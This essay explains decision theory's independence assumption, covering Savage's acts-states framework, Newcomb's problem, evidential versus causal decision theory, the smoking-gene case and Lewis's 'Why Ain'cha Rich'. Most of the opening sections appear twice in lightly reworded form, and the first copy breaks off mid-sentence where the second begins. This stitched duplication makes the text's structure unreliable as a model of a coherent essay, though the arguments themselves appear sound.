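# Whether an agent may treat distant or counterfactual parts of the world as independent of its choice

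## Writing down what stays fixed when an agent chooses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure what will follow from each. Its methods compare the acts, and every comparison treats most of the world as the same whichever act is chosen. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella thinks about rain and wet clothes, not about whether leaving it at home would change last century's weather or the weather on Neptune.

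This habit rests on the independence assumption, which is that a given part of the world is the same whichever available act the agent chooses. People make this assumption most readily about a distant region, meaning any part of the world that the agent treats as separate from the local effects of its act. A distant region may be far away, in the past, or in a branch of history that did not happen, such as the life the agent would have led if a coin toss had gone differently.

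For most choices, the independence assumption is so plainly safe that nobody states it. Philosophers began to examine it closely after 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone else has already predicted. Physics gives further reasons for doubt. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every later time, so every present act is tied to the remote past. In quantum theory, measurements on widely separated particles give correlated results that are hard to explain with the usual causal accounts. To see whether any of this matters for a particular choice, we first need a way of writing the choice down that shows where the assumption enters.

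### Acts, states and outcomes

Most decision theorists start from the framework in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An act is something the agent can do, a state is a way the world might be for all the agent knows, and an outcome is what the agent gets from a particular act in a particular state. In practice the agent works with a short, coarse list of states, which Savage called a small world. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) recounts that Savage formally defined an act as a function from states to outcomes, so choosing an act means choosing an outcome for each state. The agent gives each state a probability and each outcome a number, called its value or utility. The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and the rule is to choose an act with the highest expected value.

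In a table with acts as rows and states as columns, Savage assigns probabilities to the columns. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) conclude in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that he could model only probabilities that stay the same whichever act the agent chooses. Anyone who uses his framework therefore assumes from the start that the states are independent of the agent's choice.

A student can get into trouble this way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has her deciding whether to study for an exam, with these values for the four outcomes:

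| | Will pass | Will not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Do not study | 5 | −2 |

She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she loses some fun by studying and gains nothing. She concludes that she is better off not studying. This is an argument from dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one act over another if it has a better outcome in every state. Adding probabilities does not change the conclusion. If p is the probability of passing, studying has an expected value of 9p − 8 and not studying has an expected value of 7p − 2, which is at least 4 higher for every p.

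This reasoning is mistaken because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. The textbook puts her probability of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. The expected value of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

That calculation lets the probability of a column change from row to row. Richard Jeffrey worked out the general theory, which, as Titelbaum notes in *Decision Theory*, extends Savage's method to states that depend probabilistically on the acts. We can instead keep Savage's requirement by redrawing the columns. Suppose that studying never makes anyone fail. Then the student may be someone who would pass either way (20%), one who would pass only by studying (70%), or one who would fail either way (10%). Studying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying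 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, as before. Studying does not change which of the three she is. Each new column describes how passing does or does not depend on her act, and one school of decision theory is based on columns of this sort.

### Newcomb's problem and three senses of independence

Savage's requirement that states not depend on acts is ambiguous because independence can be understood in three senses. The ambiguity is hard to see in the student's case because her columns fail the requirement in every relevant sense.

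- Causal independence: the act does not influence the region.
- Probabilistic independence: learning which act the agent chooses does not change the probability of anything in the region.
- Counterfactual independence: the region would have been the same had the agent chosen another act.

One event can be evidence about another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

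The standard example of a choice where all three senses differ is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick brought to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. She knows that a predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and leaving the box empty if it forecast that she would take both.

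| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nothing she does now puts money into the box or takes it out, so its contents are causally independent of her choice. But they are not probabilistically independent of it, because someone who learns that she took one box should become much more confident that the million was there.

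Whether something is counterfactually independent of an agent's choice depends on how one reads the counterfactual. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that the predictor is perfect and that the agent took both boxes and left with $1,000. Many people can hear "had she taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire" as true. They can also hear "had she taken one box, it would still have been empty" as true. Accepting the first means reasoning backward from the imagined act to what must have led to it, so philosophers call it a backtracking conditional. Accepting the second means holding fixed everything except her choice and whatever her choice influences. The contents of the box are counterfactually independent of her act only on the second reading.

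Some theorists use the non-backtracking reading to define causal independence. According to Dorst in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper count a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts if and only if it would obtain under one act exactly when it would obtain under the other. This makes causal and counterfactual independence the same by definition. Brian Hedden objects in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that causation and counterfactual dependence do not always coincide. In one of his cases, a rock is already on its way to break a window. If the agent throws her own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whether or not she throws.

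Gallow responds by distinguishing causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Her throw would be a cause of the breaking, and it may well be fair to charge her for the damage, but she has no control over whether the window breaks. Influence is what matters to someone still deciding, and the definition of causal independence above relies on it. When causation is understood as influence, the two senses agree in ordinary cases. Determinism complicates even these cases, because under deterministic laws a different act would have required a different past or a breach of the laws. Something beyond the agent's influence therefore seems to vary with her choice. Lewis preferred to allow a small breach, which he called a "miracle".

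### Two rules for the same choice

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by expected value, using probabilities conditional on each act. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p. Taking both pays $1,001,000 if the predictor has erred and $1,000 otherwise, so its expected value is 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p dollars. Taking one box is worth more whenever p exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. At the 90% accuracy that Schmidtz and Wright use, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000. At 95%, the figures are $950,000 and $51,000.

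The accuracy in this calculation is the probability of the prediction given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with observing that a record of being right 90% of the time might instead give the probability of the choice given the prediction, and that the two probabilities can be very different. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10 people, of whom 9 do it, and two-boxing for 990, of whom 891 do it. Both kinds of forecast are right 90% of the time, but of the 108 people who take one box, only 9 find a million.

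Causal decision theory ranks acts by expected value while holding fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Her act has no influence on whether it is there, so q stays the same when she compares the acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every q, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

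In general form, with A for an act, O for an outcome and u for its value, the evidential formula is

EU(A) = sum over O of P(O|A) × u(A,O)

and the causal formula is

CEU(A) = sum over O of [ sum over K of P(K) × P(O|A,K) ] × u(A,O).

Here P(O|A) is the probability of O given A. Each K is a dependency hypothesis, David Lewis's term for a full statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its act. In Newcomb's problem there are two that matter: "the million is there whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, sets out how little separates the formulas. By ordinary probability theory, P(O|A) is itself a sum over the dependency hypotheses:

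P(O|A) = sum over K of P(K|A) × P(O|A,K).

The evidential rule weights each dependency hypothesis by its probability given the act, P(K|A), and the causal rule weights it by its unconditional probability, P(K). If the hypotheses are probabilistically independent of the acts, these weights are equal and the rules give the same result. The rules can differ only when K and A are correlated even though A does not influence K.

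One can describe the same dispute as a quarrel over which columns are fit to use. Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table for Newcomb's problem:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now, and with 90% on the left column and 10% on the right, Savage's own method favours one box, with an expected $900,000 against $101,000. An evidential decision theorist can defend this table, because the predictor is equally likely to be correct whichever act the agent chooses. A causal decision theorist must reject it. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's act determines whether it is correct, and she influences which column is actual just as the student influenced whether he or she passed. The evidentialist likewise objects to the original table, because the probabilities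 of its columns change with the act. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts it, each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

### What a dependency hypothesis contains

The causal formula took about a decade to reach its present form, and its history shows the reason for K. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals. The agent asks how probable it is that she would find a million if she took one box, rather than how probable the million is given that she takes one box. Gibbard and Harper developed and published the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978).

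Their rule works when there is a fact about what would happen under each act. Gallow describes a case where there may be none. The agent can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the rule gives the bet an expected value of zero, the same as keeping the money. That is wrong, because the bet loses at least $99 however the coin lands.

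Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), avoided this by stating the dependency hypotheses in terms of chances. Even if it is indeterminate how the coin would land, it is determinate that the chance of heads would be one half. For Lewis, a dependency hypothesis is a set of conditionals, one per act, each giving the chances there would be if the agent did that act. Brian Skyrms distrusted counterfactuals, which he thought ambiguous, and took each K to be a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect the outcome. Gallow shows that each act has the same value under both versions if one set of hypotheses is a finer division of the other and the agent has no special evidence about how chance events will turn out.

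Lewis called his hypotheses act-independent "in a causal sense, though not necessarily in the probabilistic sense" (quoted in Gallow). Causal decision theory keeps Savage's requirement, but "independent" means causally independent.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, offers a notation that covers both rules. The value of an act is the average value of the ways the world might be, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she does it. An evidential decision theorist supposes an act by reasoning as if she had learned of it. A causal decision theorist supposes it by imagining the act while leaving the probabilities of the dependency hypotheses unchanged. A proposition is suppositionally independent of the choice if supposing any of the acts leaves its probability unchanged. This condition expresses the independence assumption as an equation, and which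 propositions satisfy it depends on the kind of supposition used.

### The smoking gene

Medical examples make a better case for the causal rule than Newcomb's problem does. Nobody meets Newcomb's predictor, and readers who feel no pull toward taking both boxes may suspect that the rule is a trick. Cavalcanti, adapting a case from Huw Price, supposes scientists discover that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that a gene is responsible for the link between them. The gene occurs in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Nearly everyone who carries it develops cancer, and hardly anyone else does. The gene is a common cause, meaning an earlier event or condition that influences two others and so makes them correlated although neither affects the other. Among people with the gene, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it.

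Fred knows all this and enjoys smoking. He values smoking without cancer at 1, abstaining without cancer at 0, smoking with cancer at −99 and abstaining with cancer at −100. By the evidential rule, smoking is worth 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19 and abstaining is worth 0.02 × (−100) = −2, so Fred should abstain even though smoking would do him no harm.

The causal rule reverses the ranking. The dependency hypotheses are that Fred has the gene and that he lacks it, and his choice does not affect which is true. Suppose that all carriers get cancer and no one else does, and that Fred thinks he is as likely to smoke as not. His probability of carrying the gene is halfway between 20% and 2%, or 11%. Smoking is worth 0.11 × (−99) + 0.89 × 1 = −10, and abstaining is worth 0.11 × (−100) = −11. Changing the probability of the gene would change both totals, but smoking would still be worth 1 more than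 abstaining.

Most people side with the causal rule here. Nozick described a similar case in which Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inheritable disease that is associated with an inclination towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but taking up athletics would be welcome evidence that he is the other man's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis. Evidential decision theorists reply with the tickle defence, which holds that Fred already learns from his craving whatever he could learn about the gene from smoking. If that is right, their rule lets him smoke too.

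The example also assumes that Fred is sure of the genetics, which is a strong assumption. Schmidtz and Wright insist that someone unsure of the causal structure should put that uncertainty into the table. The causal formula allows this, because a dependency hypothesis can include the claim that smoking causes cancer. Suppose that smoking, if it does cause cancer, raises the risk from 2% to 20%. Smoking then leaves Fred worse off by 17 on balance (−19 against −2), whereas if the gene is to blame, smoking leaves him better off by 1. If his probability that smoking is the cause is above 1 in 18, or about 5.6%, causal decision theory also recommends that he quit, so the independence assumption can be a bad one to act on even when it is probably true.

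### The case for taking both boxes, and the case for taking one

The best argument for the causal rule is dominance, restricted to states the agent does not influence. Let H be a proposition, such as that the million is in the box. In Elga's precise version of the argument, the agent should take both boxes if three conditions hold. She is certain that she has no present influence over whether H is true. She prefers every possible world where H is true and she takes both boxes to every possible world where H is true and she takes one. She has the same preference among worlds where H is false. The student reasoning about the exam had both preferences but lacked the certainty.

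*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with a friend who shares all the agent's aims and has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or holds a million. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, and it is odd to go against the known advice of a better-informed friend with the same aims.

The textbook also has an exercise that I would count, if evidential decision theory were a business, as a serious liability on its books.

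## Writing down what stays fixed when an agent chooses

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure what will follow from each. Its methods compare the acts while treating most of the world as the same whichever one the agent chooses. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella thinks about rain and wet clothes, not about whether leaving it at home would change last century's weather or the weather on Neptune.

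This habit rests on the independence assumption, which is that a given part of the world is the same whichever available act the agent chooses. People make this assumption most readily about a distant region, meaning any part of the world that the agent sets apart from the local effects of its act. A distant region may be far away in space, in the past, or in a branch of history that did not happen, such as the life the agent would have led if a coin had landed differently.

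For most choices the assumption is so plainly safe that nobody states it. Philosophers began to examine it closely after 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone else has already predicted. Physics raises further doubts. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix its state at every later time, so the remote past and the laws determine every present act. In quantum theory, measurements on widely separated particles give correlated results that are hard to explain causally in the usual ways. To see whether any of this matters for a particular choice, we first need to write the choice down in a way that shows where the assumption enters.

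### Acts, states and outcomes

Most decision theorists start from the framework that Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be, as far as the agent knows. In practice the agent works with a short, coarse list of states, which Savage called a small world. An outcome is what the agent gets from a particular act in a particular state. Formally, as *Language-based Decisions* (2021) recounts, Savage defined an act as a function from states to outcomes, so choosing an act settles which outcome the agent gets in each state. The agent assigns a probability to each state and a numerical value, or utility, to each outcome. The expected value of an act is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and the rule is to choose an act with the highest expected value.

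In a table with acts as rows and states as columns, Savage assigns probabilities to the columns. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) conclude in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that he could therefore model only probabilities that stay the same whichever act the agent chooses. Anyone who uses his framework has already assumed that the states are independent of the agent's choice.

A student can get into trouble this way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has her deciding whether to study for an exam, with these values for the four outcomes:

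| | Will pass | Will not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Do not study | 5 | −2 |

She reasons that whether she is going to pass or fail, studying would mean less fun and gain her nothing. She concludes that she is better off not studying. This argument relies on dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one act over another if its outcome is better in every state. Adding probabilities to the columns does not change the conclusion. If p is the probability of passing, studying is worth 9p − 8 and not studying is worth 7p − 2, which is at least 4 more for every p.

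This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that whether she passes depends on whether she studies. In the textbook, her probability of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

That calculation lets the probability of a column change from row to row. Richard Jeffrey worked out the general theory of such calculations, which, as Titelbaum notes in *Decision Theory*, extends Savage's method to states that depend probabilistically on the acts. We can instead keep Savage's requirement and redraw the columns. Suppose that studying never makes anyone fail. Then the student may be someone who would pass either way (20%), pass only by studying (70%), or fail either way (10%). Studying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5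 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, as before. Studying does not change which of these three kinds of student she is. Each new column describes whether and how passing depends on her act, and one school of decision theory is based on columns of this sort.

### Newcomb's problem and three senses of independence

Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts is ambiguous, because "independent" can mean three different things. The student's case does not show this, because her columns fail the requirement on all three meanings.

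- Causal independence: the act does not influence the region.
- Probabilistic independence: learning which act the agent chooses does not change the probability of anything in the region.
- Counterfactual independence: the region would have been the same had the agent chosen another act.

One event can be evidence about another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, although the first toss does not affect the second.

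Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice for which these senses differ. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all this.

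| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The box's contents are causally independent of her choice, since nothing she does now puts money into the box or takes it out. They are still probabilistically dependent on it, because someone who learns that she took one box should become much more confident that the million was there.

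Whether something is counterfactually independent of an agent's choice depends on how one reads the counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines that the predictor is perfect and that the agent took both boxes and left with $1,000. Many people can hear "had she taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire" as true. They can also hear "had she taken one box, it would still have been empty" as true. Philosophers call the first conditional backtracking, because accepting it means reasoning backward from the imagined act to what must have led up to it. The second holds fixed everything except her choice and whatever her choice influences. The contents of the box are counterfactually independent of her act only on the second reading.

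Some theorists use the non-backtracking reading to define causal independence. According to Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper count a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts when it would obtain under one act if and only if it would obtain under the other. This makes causal and counterfactual independence the same by definition. Brian Hedden objects in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that causation and counterfactual dependence do not always go together. In one of his cases, a rock is already on its way to break a window. If the agent throws her own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whether or not she throws.

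Gallow answers by distinguishing causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Her throw would be a cause of the breaking, and it may well be fair to make her pay for the window, but she has no control over whether it breaks. Influence is what matters to someone still deciding, and the definition of causal independence above uses this notion. When causation is understood as influence, causal and counterfactual independence agree in ordinary cases. Determinism complicates this agreement, because under deterministic laws a different act would have required a different past or a breach of the laws, so something beyond the agent's influence seems to vary with her choice. The philosopher David Lewis preferred to allow a small breach, which he called a "miracle".

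### Two rules for the same choice

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by expected value, using probabilities conditional on each act. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p. Taking both pays $1,001,000 if the predictor has erred and $1,000 otherwise, so its expected value is $1,001,000(1 − p) + $1,000p, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. Taking one box is therefore worth more when p exceeds 0.5005, which requires a predictor only slightly better than chance. At the 90% accuracy that Schmidtz and Wright use, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. At 95%, the figures are $950,000 and $51,000.

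The accuracy in this calculation is the probability of the prediction given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the observation that a 90% success record might instead give the probability of the choice given the prediction, and the two can be very different. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10 people, 9 of whom take one box, and two-boxing for 990 people, 891 of whom take both. Each kind of forecast is right 90% of the time, but only 9 of the 108 people who take one box find a million.

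Causal decision theory ranks acts by expected value while holding fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Her act cannot influence whether it is there, so q is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every q, and the predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation.

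In general form, with A for an act, O for an outcome and u for its value, the evidential formula is

EU(A) = sum over O of P(O|A) × u(A,O)

and the causal formula is

CEU(A) = sum over O of [ sum over K of P(K) × P(O|A,K) ] × u(A,O).

Here P(O|A) is the probability of O given A. Each K is a dependency hypothesis, Lewis's term for a full statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its act. In Newcomb's problem there are two that matter: "the million is there whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, sets out how little separates the formulas. By ordinary probability theory, P(O|A) is itself a sum over the dependency hypotheses:

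P(O|A) = sum over K of P(K|A) × P(O|A,K).

The evidential rule weights each dependency hypothesis K by its probability given the act, P(K|A), while the causal rule uses its unconditional probability, P(K). If the hypotheses are probabilistically independent of the acts, these weights are equal and the rules always recommend the same act. Their recommendations can differ only when K and A are correlated even though A does not influence K.

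One can describe the same dispute as a quarrel over which columns are fit to use. Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table for Newcomb's problem:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now, and with 90% on the left column and 10% on the right, Savage's own method favours one box, with an expected payoff of $900,000 against $101,000 for two. An evidential decision theorist can defend this table, because the predictor is equally likely to be correct whichever act the agent chooses. A causal decision theorist must reject it. The prediction already exists, so the agent's act makes it correct or mistaken, and she influences which column is actual just as the student influenced whether passing was. The evidentialist objects in a similar way to the original table, because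 the probabilities of its columns vary with the act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that each camp accuses the other of a mistake like the student's.

### What a dependency hypothesis contains

The causal formula took about a decade to reach its present form, and its history explains why it contains a K. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals. The agent asks how probable it is that she would find a million if she took one box, rather than how probable the million is given that she takes one box. Gibbard and Harper developed and published the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978).

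Their rule works when there is a fact about what would happen under each act. Gallow describes a case where there may be no such fact. An agent can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the rule wrongly gives the bet an expected value of zero, the same as keeping the money.

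Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), avoided this by stating the dependency hypotheses in terms of chances. Although it may be indeterminate how the coin would land, the chance of heads would determinately be one half. Each hypothesis is a set of conditionals, one per act, giving the chances that would obtain if the agent performed that act. Brian Skyrms distrusted counterfactuals, which he thought ambiguous, and took each K to be a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect the outcome. Gallow shows that the two versions give every act the same value if one set of hypotheses is a finer division of the other and the agent has no special evidence about how chance events will turn out.

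Lewis, as quoted by Gallow, called his hypotheses act-independent "in a causal sense, though not necessarily in the probabilistic sense". Causal decision theory keeps Savage's requirement, with "independent" meaning causally independent.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) offers a notation that covers both evidential and causal decision theory. The value of an act is the average value of the ways the world might be, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she does it. An evidential decision theorist supposes an act by reasoning as if she had learned of it, while a causal decision theorist imagines the act and leaves the probabilities of the dependency hypotheses unchanged. Elga calls a proposition suppositionally independent of the choice if supposing any of the acts leaves its probability unchanged. This expresses the independence assumption as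 an equation, and which propositions satisfy it depends on the kind of supposition used.

### The smoking gene

Medical examples make a better case for the causal rule than Newcomb's problem does. Nobody meets Newcomb's predictor, and readers who feel no pull toward taking both boxes may suspect that the rule is a trick. Cavalcanti, adapting a case from Huw Price, supposes that scientists discover that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that a gene is responsible for the link between them. The gene occurs in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Nearly everyone who carries it develops cancer, and hardly anyone else does. The gene is a common cause, which is an earlier event or condition that influences two others and so makes them correlated although neither affects the other. Among people with the gene, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people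 without it.

Fred knows all this and enjoys smoking. He values smoking without cancer at 1, abstaining without cancer at 0, smoking with cancer at −99 and abstaining with cancer at −100. By the evidential rule, smoking is worth 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19 and abstaining is worth 0.02 × (−100) = −2, so Fred should abstain even though smoking is harmless.

The causal rule reverses the ranking. The dependency hypotheses are that Fred has the gene and that he lacks it, and his choice does not affect which is true. Suppose that all carriers get cancer and no one else does, and that Fred thinks he is as likely to smoke as not. His probability of carrying the gene is then 11%, halfway between 20% and 2%. Smoking is worth 0.11 × (−99) + 0.89 × 1 = −10, and abstaining is worth 0.11 × (−100) = −11. A different probability for the gene would change both totals, but smoking would still be better by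 1.

Most people side with the causal rule here. Nozick described a similar case in which Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inheritable disease associated with an inclination towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but taking up athletics would be welcome evidence that he is the other man's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis. Evidential decision theorists can reply with the tickle defence, which holds that Fred's craving already gives him any evidence about the gene that his smoking could. If that is right, their rule also lets him smoke.

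The example also assumes that Fred is sure of the genetics, which is a strong assumption. Schmidtz and Wright think that someone unsure of the causal structure should put that uncertainty into the table. The causal formula can handle this, because a dependency hypothesis can include "smoking causes cancer". Suppose that if smoking does cause cancer, it raises the risk from 2% to 20%. Smoking then leaves Fred worse off by 17 on balance (−19 against −2), whereas if the gene is the cause, smoking leaves him better off by 1. The two possibilities balance when his probability that smoking is the cause is 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. Above that, a causal decision theorist in Fred's position quits as well, even if the independence assumption is probably true.

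### The case for both boxes and the case for one

The best argument for the causal rule is dominance, restricted to states the agent does not influence. Let H be a proposition, such as that the million is in the box. According to Elga, the agent should take both boxes if three conditions hold. First, she is certain that she has no present influence over whether H is true. Second, she prefers every way the world could be in which H is true and she takes both boxes to every way in which H is true and she takes one. Third, she has the same preference where H is false. The student's reasoning about the exam met the second and third conditions but not the first.

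*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or holds a million. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, and it is odd to go against a better-informed friend who shares all one's aims.

An exercise in the same textbook should trouble evidential decision theorists. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays 100,000. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes, because the evidential rule would then compare two known sums. She can foresee this, so she expects that the box would be empty if it were opened. With a 95% accurate predictor, her expected payoff is 51,000 if she refuses to pay and 850,000 if she pays and then takes only the closed box. She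 therefore pays 100,000 to avoid learning something that bears on her choice.

One-boxers reply that they end up richer. With a 95% accurate predictor, they get 950,000 on average, while two-boxers get 51,000. Since everyone in the story wants only money, one-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poorer if theirs is the smart choice.

The taunt gave Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) its title. Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally, so there was no million in front of the two-boxers when they chose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a comparison with air travel. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich. The rich one-boxers had a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and took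 the smaller sum.

Lewis did not claim that this reply should convert anyone. He looked for a version that one-boxers would have to accept, which would show that any standard of rationality could leave its followers poor if a predictor chose to punish them. To test this, he imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that the million will now go to whoever makes the choice that is irrational by evidential decision theory. No such predictor is possible. If taking one box were irrational by that theory, the million would go to people who take one box, which would make taking one box rational by the same theory. An evidential decision theorist therefore cannot expect, when choosing, that the irrational will get the million and the rational will not. This leaves the theorist no reason to grant that rationality could make people poor in this way, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

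Later authors have mostly accepted the standoff. In *Richness and rationality*, Adam Bales argues that the wealth argument does not settle the matter. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer concede that rational choice has some connection with riches, but only with the riches that the choice creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial truce, on which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should train herself in advance to take one box, although taking one box will still be irrational when she does it.

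The wealth argument seems to carry weight only with people who already judge a choice by what it indicates. The dominance argument also has a weakness, which is that it requires certainty that the choice does not influence the prediction. Schmidtz and Wright say that they would take one box if they could not rule out such influence, and the stakes support this. On their figures, taking one box is better by $799,000 if the choice influences the prediction, and taking both is better by $1,000 if it does not. The two options have equal expected value when the probability of influence is 1 in 800, so a causal decision theorist should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.8% sure that there is no trick, such as a hidden trapdoor that removes the money when she reaches for the second box.

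### Which events lie outside the act's influence

The causal formula favours taking two boxes only with a further premise, which Cavalcanti makes explicit. Once K is settled, the choice of act must make no difference to the probability of any event O outside the act's influence, so that P(O|A,K) = P(O|K). Without this premise, the mathematics allows a direct link between the choice and the money. To apply the premise, causal decision theorists must first supply a list of the events that lie outside the act's influence.

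Evidential decision theorists need only conditional probabilities, not a list of what stays fixed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as one attraction of their rule and notes that Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy.

With a list in hand, the treatment of a distant region is simple. Cavalcanti separates the results a that the act can influence from the events b that it cannot, and the causal probability of getting both becomes

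sum over K of P(K) × P(a|A,K) × P(b|K).

The act A appears only in the factor for a, and b cannot depend on a, because then the agent could influence b through a. If the agent's total value is the sum of a local part and a distant part, the distant part adds the same amount to every act, so the agent can drop it without changing the ranking. (If the value is not a sum, say because a gift is worth sending only if a faraway friend is still alive, the region still matters, but its probabilities are the same for each act.) An evidential decision theorist can safely drop the distant part only if the region is also probabilistically independent of the act.

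In Newcomb's problem, the list of what stays fixed contains what happened before the choice. Cavalcanti notes that relativity allows a much longer list. The future light cone of an event is the set of events that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. If nothing travels faster than light, an act influences nothing outside its future light cone. The list then includes the whole past, along with every event too far away for light from the act to reach by the time it happens.

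Such general physics does not cover every case. A decision to smoke could alter Fred's genes without violating relativity, and people rule that out because of what they know about genetics. Cavalcanti concludes that the list of what stays fixed should come from the best scientific theories of the situation at hand, and that causal decision theorists must be able to use it consistently in all decision problems. Someone who treats the contents of the opaque box as beyond her influence because the predictor filled it yesterday must therefore treat everything else that happened yesterday the same way.

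## Checking whether the act can affect the distant region

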